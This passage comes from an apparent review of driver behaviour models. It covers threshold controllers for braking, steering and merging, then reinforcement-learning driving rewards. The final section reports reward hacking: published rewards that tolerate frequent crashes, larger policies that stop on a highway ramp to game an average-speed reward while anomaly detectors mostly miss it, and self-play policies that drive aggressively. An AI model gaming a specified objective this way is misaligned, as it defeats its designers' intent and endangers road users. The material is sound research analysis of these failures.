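The two models predict different behaviour near the 2 s threshold. A maximiser should keep a longer average headway when her control is less precise. If her headway varies by up to 0.5 s in either direction, an average of 2.2 s will take her below 2 s part of the time. She needs an average of 2.5 s to avoid the penalty completely. A driver who simply reacts when she crosses 2 s has no such reason to leave extra room. Distraction, fog or an erratic car in front should therefore lengthen the maximiser's headway.

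The evidence is mixed. In Kashifi's data, people on the phone wanted longer headways on average, as a maximiser would. In the experiment by Lewis-Evans and colleagues, mental arithmetic did not change the speed at which driving began to feel harder or riskier. However, the first result is about behaviour and the second is about feelings, and Fuller's theory also predicts that distracted drivers will leave more room.

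Incentives offer another test. A maximiser will accept a smaller margin if she gains enough time, but a driver with a strict limit will not. The airfield drivers who cut their margins when they were late were evidently not following a strict limit. To see what drivers follow instead, researchers could pay them to arrive earlier and raise the payment in small steps. If their margins shrank a little with each step, that would favour a continuous trade-off between margin and time. If their margins stayed the same over several steps and then dropped suddenly, that would favour the separate comfort and dread boundaries that Bärgman and colleagues proposed. Researchers would have to analyse each driver separately, because an average over drivers whose margins drop at different points would also decline smoothly.

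## Threshold models that run as controllers

A driver who acts only past a limit is harder to program than to describe, because the programmer has to choose what the driver monitors, the value at which she acts and how far she corrects. Several groups have made these choices and built computer models that brake, steer or merge. All of these models also contain a target or a maximum, because a threshold determines when a car should act but not what it should do next.

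### When to start braking

An early example came from research on adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed but slows it for traffic ahead. Goodrich, Boer and Inoue (1998), in *Brake Initiation and Braking Dynamics*, wanted to predict when a driver would brake for a car that had just cut in. Their driver model has three skills: holding a speed, following at a chosen headway, and braking to avoid a collision. The model keeps using its current skill while the situation is good enough for it, and otherwise switches to braking.

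To decide what is good enough, the model compares a benefit with a cost. The benefit depends on the inverse of the time to collision, which is zero, not infinite, when the gap is steady. The cost depends on headway. Goodrich and colleagues estimated both from people's behaviour in a simulator. The benefit is the share of non-braking moments in which the inverse time to collision was higher than it is now. The cost is the share of braking episodes that began at a longer headway than the present one. The driver carries on as long as

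$$\text{benefit} \ge b \times \text{cost},$$

where $b$ is the weight she gives to the cost.

Suppose the benefit is 0.3 and the cost is 0.8. If $b$ is 0.20, the weighted cost is 0.16, which is below the benefit, so the driver carries on. If $b$ is 0.53, the weighted cost is 0.42, which is above the benefit, so she brakes. She has no single limit on closing speed, unlike Simon's house seller, who compares every offer with one acceptance price. She tolerates faster closing at a headway of 3 s than at 1 s.

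In the simulator, ten people drove with cruise control at 20 m/s while another car cut in 0.5, 1.25 or 2 s ahead. With $b$ at 0.20, the rule misclassified 10% of the sampled moments, predicting braking that did not happen in 2% and missing actual braking in 8%. With $b$ at 0.53, total errors rose to 13%, but missed braking fell to 5%. The lower value predicts people better, but a cruise control designer might prefer the higher one, since needless braking is usually less serious than failing to brake. Both error rates would probably be higher on new data, because Goodrich and colleagues chose $b$ using the same data they used to test the rule.

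The threshold only starts the braking. To reproduce what happens next, the researchers used model predictive control that penalizes closing speed and deviation from a desired headway. There is some evidence that drivers have such a target headway. On a test track, two professional drivers settled at average headways of 1.47 s and 2.01 s, and neither driver's headway varied significantly with speed. However, the researchers had asked them to establish a natural following distance, which may have encouraged them to aim for one.

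How hard a car brakes also matters to the people in it. In another test-track experiment, the driver rejected one automatic response because the car braked too hard when it was closing only slowly on the car ahead. Even a rule that gets the timing of braking exactly right could produce that response.

### The Driver's Risk Field

Goodrich and colleagues modelled only speed and braking. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) presents a threshold controller that also steers. The controller extends the risk field that Kolekar and colleagues had measured in their obstacle experiment, which covered only one speed on a straight road.

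In the Driver's Risk Field model, perceived risk is the believed probability of an event times its consequence. The field gives the probability. It covers the road ahead and is high where the driver thinks her car is likely to be in the next few seconds. Because her perception and steering are imprecise, the field is wider than the car's exact path.

The model first predicts that path by assuming that the driver holds the steering angle $\delta$. The car then follows an arc of radius

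$$R_{\text{car}} = \frac{L}{\tan\delta},$$

where $L$ is the distance between the front and rear axles. At a point that is $s$ metres along the arc and $d$ metres to one side of it, the strength of the field is

$$z = a(s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The height $a$ and the width $\sigma$ are

$$a(s) = p\,(s - v\,t_{\text{la}})^2, \qquad \sigma_i = (m + k_i|\delta|)\,s + c,$$

where $v$ is speed and $i$ is 1 on the inside of a bend and 2 on the outside. The field has six parameters.

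| Parameter | What it controls | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | How steeply the field rises toward the car | 0.0064 |
| $t_{\text{la}}$ | How far ahead the driver looks, in seconds | 3.5 |
| $m$ | How much the field widens with distance on a straight road | 0.001 |
| $c$ | Width at the car, set to a quarter of the car's own width, in metres | 0.5 |
| $k_1$ | Extra widening on the inside of a bend | 0 |
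| $k_2$ | Extra widening on the outside of a bend | 1.38 |

At 10 m/s the field reaches 35 m ahead and has a height of 7.8 at the car. At 20 m/s it reaches 70 m and has a height of 31.4, so doubling the speed doubles the length and quadruples the height. The field also widens when the driver turns the wheel, which gives the driver a reason to slow down for bends. Because $k_2$ is larger than $k_1$, the field widens more on the outside of the bend, which makes the model cut corners as people do.

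The consequences come from a map that gives every point around the car a cost. The driver's own lane costs 0, the ground beyond the lane boundary 500 and another car 2,500. Perceived risk is the sum, over all points on a grid, of cost times field strength:

$$C = \sum_{x,y} \text{cost}(x,y)\; z(x,y).$$

This number has no natural unit, so it is meaningful only in comparison with the driver's limit $C_t$, which is 3,000 for normal driving.

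The model differs from zero-risk theory in applying its threshold to what the driver does rather than to whether she perceives any risk, although Kolekar and colleagues present it as a version of that theory. For a driver at 20 m/s, risk begins when an obstacle straight ahead enters the field, at a headway of 3.5 s, and rises smoothly as the headway shrinks. The height of the field at the obstacle is 0.6 at 3 s, 5.8 at 2 s and 16 at 1 s. The model is compatible with the slight rise in felt risk that some experiments found in the safer range, provided that people can feel a little risk without acting on it.

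### From risk to steering and speed

At each step, the controller compares perceived risk with the limit $C_t$, and speed with a desired speed.

| | Slower than desired | Faster than desired |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk below the limit** | Speed up and steer in line with the road | Slow down and steer in line with the road |
| **Risk above the limit** | Steer just enough to get below the limit and keep speeding up. If steering cannot do this, steer to minimise risk and slow down. | Steer to minimise risk and slow down |

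This is a threshold controller because the modelled driver corrects "just enough" to make the risk acceptable, so the car may stay well off centre. Kolekar and colleagues point out that steering to minimise risk would always return the car to the middle of the lane.

The braking rule for a driver who is slower than she wants to be, but cannot get below the limit by steering, is odd. If $C_{\text{op}}$ is the lowest risk that steering can achieve, the new speed is

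$$v_{k+1} = v_k + k_{vc}\,(C_{\text{op}} - C_k),$$

where $k_{vc}$ is a positive constant. Read literally, this makes her brake in proportion to how much steering helps, and if steering doesn't help at all, she doesn't brake. The amount by which $C_{\text{op}}$ exceeds the limit would be a more sensible basis for braking, since that is the risk she still has to remove.

Threshold steering also has a basic defect. Suppose a car at 20 m/s points one degree away from the direction of the road. It drifts sideways at 0.35 m/s, and nothing happens until it gets close enough to the edge of the lane to pass the risk limit. The driver then steers just enough to reduce the risk, drifts across to the other edge and corrects again. If she has 2 m of free width, she crosses the lane about every six seconds. Kolekar and colleagues call this bouncing. They prevent it with a second steering rule,

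$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + k_h\,(\phi_{\text{road}} - \phi_{\text{car}}),$$

which turns the car until its predicted heading $\phi_{\text{car}}$ matches that of the road. The driver is thus indifferent to where she is in the lane but has a target for the direction she points in. Real drivers may well do something similar, but this means that the smooth steering in the model comes from a set-point rule.

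### Seven scenarios and one volunteer

Kolekar and colleagues ran the model through seven scenarios and compared it with earlier studies of human driving, which Kolekar describes in a supplement.

| Scenario | What the model did | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Cut tighter bends more and took them more slowly | 4 drivers on mountain roads in China; 8,400 cars on US highways |
| Lane width | Drove faster and varied its position more in wide lanes | 28 and 24 drivers in two simulators |
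| Parked car partly in the lane | Moved away and slowed down | 29 drivers in a simulator |
| Parked cars beside the lane | Moved away from cars on one side; drove more slowly between cars on both sides | 12 people in a steering game |
| Following | Kept almost the same headway at two speeds; braked harder when it approached faster | About 185,000 pairs of vehicles in China; 12 drivers on a runway |
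| Overtaking | Took more distance, and began at a longer time to collision, when the other car was faster | 8 drivers on an airfield; 45 drivers on ordinary roads |
| Oncoming traffic | Moved away and slowed down | 6,599 observations on a Finnish road, where drivers moved away but did not slow significantly |

It is impressive that one set of equations handles all of these, whereas most driver models cover only one. But the evidence is weaker than this range suggests, because all the fitted parameters come from a single volunteer, a 25-year-old man who drove a simulator version of the track ten times at his normal pace and ten times at a faster one. To model the faster drives, the researchers kept the same field but raised the rate of acceleration, the risk limit (from 3,000 to 5,200) and the desired speed (from 78 to 94 km/h). Most of the model's path then stayed within the spread of his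 own drives.

The comparisons with other people cover only trends. For instance, both the model and real drivers go faster in wider lanes, but the researchers did not test whether the model predicts how much faster. When following another car, the model kept longer headways than the average driver in the Chinese data. The comparison for cars parked on both sides is especially weak, because players of the steering game could not choose their speed, which the game set according to their position on the road.

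Most of these trends also don't distinguish a threshold model from other models, since any reasonable model slows down for a tight bend and moves away from a parked car. The exception might be how position varies in wide lanes, since a driver with a threshold has more room to ignore errors. However, Kolekar measured the model's variation on a stretch of road with a 200 m radius bend, so some of it probably comes from cutting the corner. A fairer test would give a risk-minimising controller the same field and compare its errors with the threshold controller's.

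Two failures are more informative. After overtaking, the model did not return properly to its own lane, because the overtaking lane has a cost of only 3.5 per point, which was low enough for the model to stay there. Kolekar and colleagues also expect the model to speed up at a junction, because it would detect the extra open road but not the cars still hidden from view. Both failures arise because the model does not try to reduce perceived risk that is already below its limit, and a danger missing from its map does not add to that risk.

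### Whether a target requires a path

Kolekar and colleagues reject the theories of Wilde and Fuller partly because models that hold risk or difficulty at some level "will always follow a reference trajectory", such as the centre of the lane. They are right that real drivers don't do this, but the argument does not work against Fuller's theory, in which drivers have a preferred range of difficulty and make no correction inside it.

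It fails even against a driver with an exact target. Risk is one number, while a driver controls both speed and position, so many combinations give the same risk. If the target is 3,000, she might reach it in the middle of the lane at 95 km/h, or 0.6 m to either side at 80 km/h. She can move among these combinations without missing her target. A driver must stay in the middle only if she minimises risk at a given speed or has a target for position, as MacAdam's driver does.

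Threshold and target models differ when risk is below the limit, where only a driver with a target has to speed up or wander toward the edge to raise the risk. In many of the seven scenarios, however, a narrow lane or a tight bend keeps the model close to its limit, where a target of 3,000 would produce much the same driving. The scenarios are therefore better evidence that the field measures risk than that drivers use a threshold rather than a target.

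### A plan, a belief and two thresholds

In the seven scenarios, unlike in real traffic, the other cars never react to the model. When two drivers merge, for example, each driver's best action depends on what the other does. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) therefore model two drivers together in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*.

Each driver has a plan for the next few seconds. In their simplest version, cars move along fixed tracks that join at one point, so the plan consists only of accelerations. The driver chooses the plan that minimises

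$$\sum_t (v_t - v_d)^2 + a_t^2,$$

where $v_t$ is her speed, $v_d$ the speed she wants and $a_t$ her use of the pedals. The formula contains nothing about collisions.

She also has a belief about where the other car will be, in the form of a probability for each position at each moment. She bases it on how the other car is moving, which the researchers treat as a form of communication. The belief is less precise further into the future. A comfortable acceleration of 1 m/s² would put the other car 4.5 m (about one car length) ahead of where a steady speed would take it after three seconds, and 12.5 m ahead after five. Perceived risk is the probability that her planned position and the other car's position will overlap.

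The driver keeps to her plan until perceived risk passes an upper threshold. She then looks for a new plan that is safe enough, starting with small changes to the old one. If she was already braking, she first tries braking harder, and considers accelerating only if that fails.

With only an upper threshold, the modeled driver would be stuck with a plan to brake after the danger had passed. The model therefore also has a lower threshold, and if risk stays below it for a set time, she replans and returns to her desired speed. She treats low risk only as a sign that the conflict is over. Fuller's range has a similar lower edge, but there the driver makes the task harder because it has become too easy.

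Siebinga and colleagues argue that a model that maximises utility would not leave a gap between the cars unless it explicitly rewarded gaps. In one simulation, two cars would have missed each other by 0.2 m, and their model enlarged the gap. But their model also has an explicit safety rule, a limit on the probability of collision. Penalising the same probability in a utility-maximising model would also have favoured a larger gap.

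### Merging in a simulator

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, fitted a later version to nine pairs of people. Each pair shared a simulator that showed both cars from above, and each person controlled only their own car's pedals. The cars approached the merge point at about 10 m/s on a collision course, and neither had the right of way. The researchers told people to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. Each pair did each of 11 variants of the task ten times, for 990 trials in total.

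The model came close to human behaviour on several measures.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a collision | 28 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Average gap at the merge point, excluding collisions | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |

Like people, simulated drivers changed their acceleration in distinct steps instead of adjusting it continuously, and a car that would have arrived ahead was more likely to merge first. The model reproduced the effect of speed differences less accurately. Simulated drivers also sometimes stopped completely after both cars had braked, which people never did.

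Siebinga and colleagues estimated each person's thresholds from how much that person had changed speed one second after gaining control. The gaps and the order of merging came later, so the model's accuracy on them is better evidence for the model than if it had been fitted to them directly. However, the researchers set ten other parameters by hand and tuned some of them, including the noise in perception and pedal use, to match the human data. They did not test the model on new people.

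The fitted upper thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. Each is the probability of a collision if the driver carried on with her plan and the other driver kept moving in much the same way. She still has several seconds to change something, so a threshold near 0.5 does not mean that she accepts a 50% chance of a crash.

The nearly identical collision counts don't show that the model and human drivers crash at the same rate or for the same reasons. With 28 collisions in 990 trials, the underlying human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%. But a model meant to predict people should sometimes crash, because people do. Engineers need simulated drivers that make mistakes to learn how an automated vehicle would cope with human drivers.

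The same property makes the model a poor template for the vehicle itself. A vehicle that copied it exactly would crash in about one of every 34 merges of this kind. Crashes are far rarer on real roads, where cars are seldom on a collision course with so little time left. The simulated drivers misjudge speed and use the pedals imprecisely. A machine can be more accurate at both, so the engineer can remove these errors and keep the thresholds and replanning. Rerunning the trials with one error-free driver in each pair would show how many collisions come from the errors and how many from waiting too long to act.

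### Who gives way

The thresholds largely determine which driver resolves the conflict. Suppose two cars are level, 4.5 s from the merge point at 10 m/s, and both drivers perceive a risk of 0.4 that will rise by 0.1 every half second if neither acts. One driver's upper threshold is 0.4 and the other's is 0.6. The first driver brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds her new speed. By the time the risk would have reached the other driver's threshold, she is 1 m behind and 2 m/s slower, and she will be 8 m behind when he reaches the merge point. The risk falls before it reaches his threshold, so he has no reason to act.

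Siebinga and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations and in the fitted thresholds.

| Pair | Left driver's upper threshold | Right driver's upper threshold | Who adjusted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | Mostly the right driver |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.63 | Mostly the left driver |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.52 | Mostly the right driver |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Both |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Both |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.54 | Both |

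The table is partly circular, because the researchers inferred that a driver had a low threshold from how early the driver acted. Still, it shows that one fixed pair of thresholds per person can describe a lasting difference between drivers across all 11 versions of the task.

The driver whose upper threshold is lower acts first, which usually means giving way. In one simulation, the left driver had an upper threshold of 0.4 and the right driver 0.6. The left driver braked and merged second. The researchers then changed only the left driver's lower threshold, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3. In that version of the model, a new plan has to bring risk below the average of the two thresholds, so the left driver now accepted plans with a risk below 0.35 instead of 0.30 and had to replan more often. When one attempt to find a plan failed, he tried accelerating instead and merged first. High speed doesn't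 add to perceived risk in this model, so even a cautious driver may speed ahead to avoid a collision.

A designer might give an automated vehicle an upper threshold of, say, 0.3 to make it safe. All 18 people in the experiment had higher thresholds. If the model is right and the cars arrive level, the vehicle would act before each of them and would usually end up behind. This matters little in a single merge. In dense traffic, though, the vehicle might have to give way to one car after another, and drivers who learned to recognise such vehicles could deliberately push in front of them.

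A low threshold could also let a tailgater set a vehicle's speed. When Siebinga and colleagues simulated one car following another on a straight road, the driver in front did more to keep the gap open, by driving above his preferred speed. Both drivers had the same thresholds, and the model treats a collision as equally risky for each. A vehicle with a low threshold would be even more likely to speed up if a driver with a high one followed closely.

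Raising the vehicle's threshold above everyone else's is a poor solution. Other drivers would usually act first, but when one did not, there would be less time to avoid a crash. Two identical vehicles would also have the same threshold, and Siebinga and colleagues warn that their model is unstable in such symmetrical conflicts, where tiny differences in the calculation can change who goes first.

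Letting the threshold depend on the situation may work better. The merging model already does this to a small extent. Compared with when the cars are level and at the same speed, the upper threshold is about 0.01 higher for a car 4 m ahead and about 0.01 lower for a car 4 m behind, so the driver behind is slightly quicker to act. An automated vehicle could use a much larger adjustment, so that it holds its speed when it has the right of way and yields early when it does not. It would still need some limit at which it acts regardless of who has priority.

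### Satisficing in driving games

The vehicle would benefit from knowing how bold the other driver is. Game theory can help it reason about this, but the usual models assume that drivers maximise their utility and expect others to do the same, which is why Siebinga and colleagues abandoned the approach. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) keeps game theory and gives each driver a safety aspiration level, $\gamma$, the lowest level of safety at which the driver is comfortable.

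Their simplest drivers don't consider what others want. An accommodating driver prefers to wait. He picks at random among the ways of waiting that have a safety score of at least $\gamma$, and proceeds only if there are none. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, since the driver treats all acceptable options alike. A non-accommodating driver prefers to proceed and does so whenever it is safe enough.

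More sophisticated drivers watch the simple ones and work out which values of $\gamma$ fit their behaviour. If an accommodating driver waits when his safest way of waiting scores 0.6, his $\gamma$ is at most 0.6. If he later proceeds when his safest way of waiting scores 0.2, his $\gamma$ is above 0.2. Each decision can narrow the range, so an automated vehicle could learn another driver's limit from a few moves instead of assuming that everyone is average.

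These more sophisticated drivers choose the action with the highest utility, which is

$$u = \begin{cases} \text{safety score} & \text{if the safety score is at most } \gamma \\ \text{progress score} & \text{if the safety score is above } \gamma. \end{cases}$$

They therefore have a threshold for safety but none for progress. Once an action is safe enough, more progress is always better, up to the top of the scale. Sarkar and colleagues also include two kinds of equilibrium (combinations of strategies that fit together) for such drivers. Drivers satisfice on safety in one kind and on the choice between waiting and proceeding in the other.

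If a designer uses the utility formula as written, it can rank an unacceptable action above an acceptable one, because safety scores run from −1 to 1 and overlap with progress scores, which run from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a fairly cautious driver has a $\gamma$ of 0.5. Waiting has a safety score of 0.9 but makes no progress, so its utility is 0. Pulling out has a safety score of 0.4, which is below her limit, so its utility is 0.4. She therefore pulls out, even though only waiting was safe enough. Adding 1 to every progress score would fix this, because any acceptable action would then score at least as high as any unacceptable one.

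Sarkar and colleagues evaluated their models on two large sets of recorded traffic and in simulations of dangerous situations. They concluded that the accommodating and non-accommodating rules are suitable for describing the simplest drivers. This is encouraging because most earlier models of such drivers assumed cruder behavior, such as only avoiding obstacles. But drivers may switch between the two rules at any time, for example out of impatience, and the model does not predict when. Because it allows either rule at each moment and has a separate safety level for each, it can fit many sequences of waiting and going after the fact. A harder test would be to set both safety levels from a driver's first few decisions and then predict the rest.

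## How a maximised driving reward produces aggressive behaviour

The more sophisticated drivers in Sarkar and colleagues' model maximise progress, but only among actions that pass a safety limit. Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning usually set no such limit. They combine a reward for progress with a penalty for collisions, and the learning algorithm maximises the sum. How aggressively the car drives then depends largely on the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

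### What goes into a driving reward

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and describes reward design as balancing safety, comfort and efficiency. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen give a recent example in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. The policies learned by self-play, with copies of the same policy driving all the moving vehicles. The table lists the main terms of their reward, where $v$ is speed in m/s and a step is 0.1 s.

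| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint (about 5 s apart at the speed limit) | 0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | $-C(1+0.1v)$, with $C$ between 0 and 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | Same formula, with its own weight |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | Between 0 and −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² | Between 0 and −0.01 per step |
| Keeping to the lane and pointing along it | Small amounts per step |
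| Moving along the road at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to 0.00025 per step |

Most of the weights vary between simulated vehicles, so that the traffic contains both careful and reckless drivers. The policy receives each vehicle's weights as part of its input, which allows a single network to learn many driving styles.

### The price of a collision

Any sum like this puts a price on a collision. Take a simpler reward that gives a car 1 point per metre and deducts 1,000 points for a crash. At 10 m/s the car earns 10 points a second, so the penalty is worth 100 seconds of driving. Now suppose the car can push into a gap instead of waiting 5 seconds for the next one. It will be 50 m further along when the drive ends, which is worth 50 points. If pushing in adds a probability $q$ of crashing, it pays whenever $q$ is below

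$$q^* = \frac{w\,\Delta d}{C + F},$$

where $w$ is the reward per metre, $\Delta d$ is the extra distance, $C$ is the penalty, and $F$ is the reward the car would otherwise still have earned, which it loses if a crash ends the drive. With 1,000 points still to earn, $q^*$ is 2.5%. A car that made ten such moves a day, each just below that limit, would crash about every four days.

Because of the term $F$, $q^*$ rises to 4.5% when only 100 points remain, so the car should, oddly, take more risks as it nears its destination. Discounting has a similar effect throughout the drive. With steps of 0.1 s and a common discount factor of 0.99, all future reward is worth only as much as ten seconds of driving at the present rate, or 100 points here, however long the trip.

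Only the ratio between the weights affects how the car drives. Doubling every weight changes nothing, but doubling only the reward for progress has the same effect as halving the penalty. The optimal-control driver models described earlier also implicitly trade danger off against other goals.

In the reward used by Sisask and colleagues, a car that collides at 10 m/s loses at most 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, plus whatever it would still have earned. A car with $C = 0.1$ loses 0.2 points for the same collision, less than the reward for one waypoint, and can keep driving. Sisask and colleagues deliberately put such cars in the training traffic and tested the finished policy with the weights at their maximum.

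A vehicle that maximises its reward need not drive recklessly if the penalty for killing someone is large enough. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving 5 seconds would justify adding about a one in 400 million chance of killing someone.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

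Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much crashing published rewards would tolerate. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. For each reward they estimated the total for a successful trip, for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and for a car that stays parked. They then looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If the three totals are $G_{\text{success}}$, $G_{\text{crash}}$ and $G_{\text{parked}}$, the number of successful trips per crash at that point is

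$$\frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

One of the rewards, from 2018, gave 1 point for crossing a junction and −10 for a collision, and took off 0.01 for every 0.2 s. A crossing that takes 4 s scores 0.8, a crash halfway across scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20 s limit scores −1. Compared with waiting, a crash is 9.1 points worse and a successful crossing is 1.8 points better, so about five successful crossings offset one crash. A car that maximises this reward should therefore drive rather than wait even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six. If each crossing is about 20 m long, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

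This was one of the two strictest of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation. The other broke even at 1.02 km per collision. The remaining seven gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, who by their rough estimate has a collision about every 2,000 km. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-road standards.

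The reward that came with CARLA in 2017 gave 1 point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, took off only 0.00002 points for a total wreck. A crash halfway through a 1 km trip still earned about 501 points, against 1,003 for arriving and none for staying parked. These figures do not predict how often a trained car will crash, because a car that can arrive safely earns more by doing so. The small penalty matters when the safe option is slower, as it is when a car has to wait for a gap.

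### When hints become goals

Rewards for arriving are rare early in training, so designers often add smaller ones for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Some designers rewarded staying near the middle of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes gives the car a reason to stay in its lane when it should move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

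Shaping can also reward aggression directly. One highway reward from 2019 gave 0.5 points for each vehicle overtaken and deducted 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Its speed term mattered far more, since it gave 1 point per step at the top speed of 80 km/h. At 30 steps per second, the rate Knox and colleagues assume, driving at top speed for a third of a second would offset the collision penalty.

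Some methods of shaping, or adding hints to a reward, are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee. All eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Tuning this way can hide a bad exchange rate, because the designer sees only how the car behaves in the situations it has met so far.

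### Holding up traffic on the ramp

A maximised reward can also produce a car that does not move. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controlled some cars, and the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the rest. The researchers wanted short journeys but trained the policy to maximise the average speed of the traffic.

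Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The reward counted every car's speed, so stopping could score higher than merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 25 m/s and one is on the ramp. If letting it in slows all 21 cars to 23 m/s, the average speed is 23 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the average is 23.8 m/s, even though that car never completes its trip. A reward for the car's own speed would instead have given it a reason to push in.

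The change came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, only one of which involved driving. In five cases the intended outcome got worse as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it dropped sharply. Giving the cars finer control over acceleration also made the intended outcome worse, while the reward stayed about the same. A designer who tests a small model and then trains a larger one with the same reward could therefore see an unexpected drop in the intended outcome.

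Automatic checks did not reliably catch the stopped cars. On the merging task, detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy rated a bad policy as more anomalous than an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Checking how average speed correlated with the true goal would have helped here, because the correlation was negative. But this was the only task where the reward and the true goal were negatively correlated, and agents exploited other rewards that correlated well with the true goal.

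Later work has tried to explain how a reward can correlate with the goal and still fail. A 2025 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues measures the correlation only in situations that a reference policy, such as an existing driver, gets into. In other situations the reward and the goal can diverge without limit, and strong optimisation may lead a policy into them. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for straying from the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on their definition but trains the policy against the true goal that would give it the worst result, among those that fit the observed correlation. This gave better worst-case results in the paper's experiments.

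The problem persists in newer models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including many in which the system exploited a badly specified objective. It argues that today's large general-purpose models can make such failures worse.

### Too timid, then too fast

Designers often set a low penalty for collisions while trying to fix overly cautious driving. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car on a simulated four-lane highway. At first they rewarded it for every second it was moving, whatever its speed. It learned to avoid collisions but became "too conservative", as one would expect, since driving slowly earned as much reward as driving fast and was presumably safer.

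The researchers then gave a large reward for accelerating or holding a high speed, and the car did nothing but speed up until it crashed. In the final version the speed reward was 0.5 per step and the collision penalty was 1, so a crash cancelled out only two steps of speed reward. A crash also ended the session and all further reward, which still discouraged crashing. Next the car began to switch endlessly between lanes, which the researchers fixed by adding a reward of 0.3 per step for staying in the right-hand lane.

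Timidity is also a problem early in training, when the car still drives badly. Suppose a successful trip earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000, and the untrained car crashes on half its attempts. Each attempt then loses 450 points on average, so the car does better by not moving and never gets the practice it needs. Driving becomes worthwhile only if the penalty is below 100. The car will learn if the designer lowers the penalty that far or raises the reward for progress to match, but if those weights are kept after training, it will also take far too much risk.

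Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Increasing the speed reward is easier, and the designer can see at once that the car no longer dawdles. But doubling that reward to get the car moving on an empty highway also halves the collision penalty relative to the speed reward at every junction, which is harder to notice.

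### What self-play policies do now

A policy that maximises reward can drive very carefully. GigaFlow, a large self-play system from 2025, covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road. However, its designers tuned nine reward terms individually, and the same policy drove the other vehicles in that test.

Simpler rewards have given worse results. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. By the test of Knox and colleagues, this reward tolerates one crash per successful trip. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report that the resulting policies "may drive rather aggressively", for example by threading through narrow gaps where a more human-like policy waits. They tested the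 policies in nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of driving data | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with 3 hours of driving data | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving data | 1.6% | 1.1% |

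A rate of 2.1% is about one at-fault collision for every seven minutes of traffic, which is far too many for a real road. It is still far below what the reward would allow, because in most scenes the policy could reach its goal without taking much risk.

Part of the problem is that a self-play policy adapts to drivers like itself. If its copies always brake when it cuts in, it can learn to cut in, which is aggressive toward drivers who do not brake. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that self-play policies almost never hit copies of themselves but caused about ten times as many collisions when driving among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Neither more training nor a more detailed reward closed the gap. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that reward-maximising policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

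Distelzweig and colleagues also compared a self-play policy with a rule-based planner on nuPlan, a standard set of driving tests scored out of 100.

| Score | Rule-based planner | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 93.8 | 62.5 |
| Comfort | 94.7 | 39.2 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Progress along the route | 90.3 | 92.3 |

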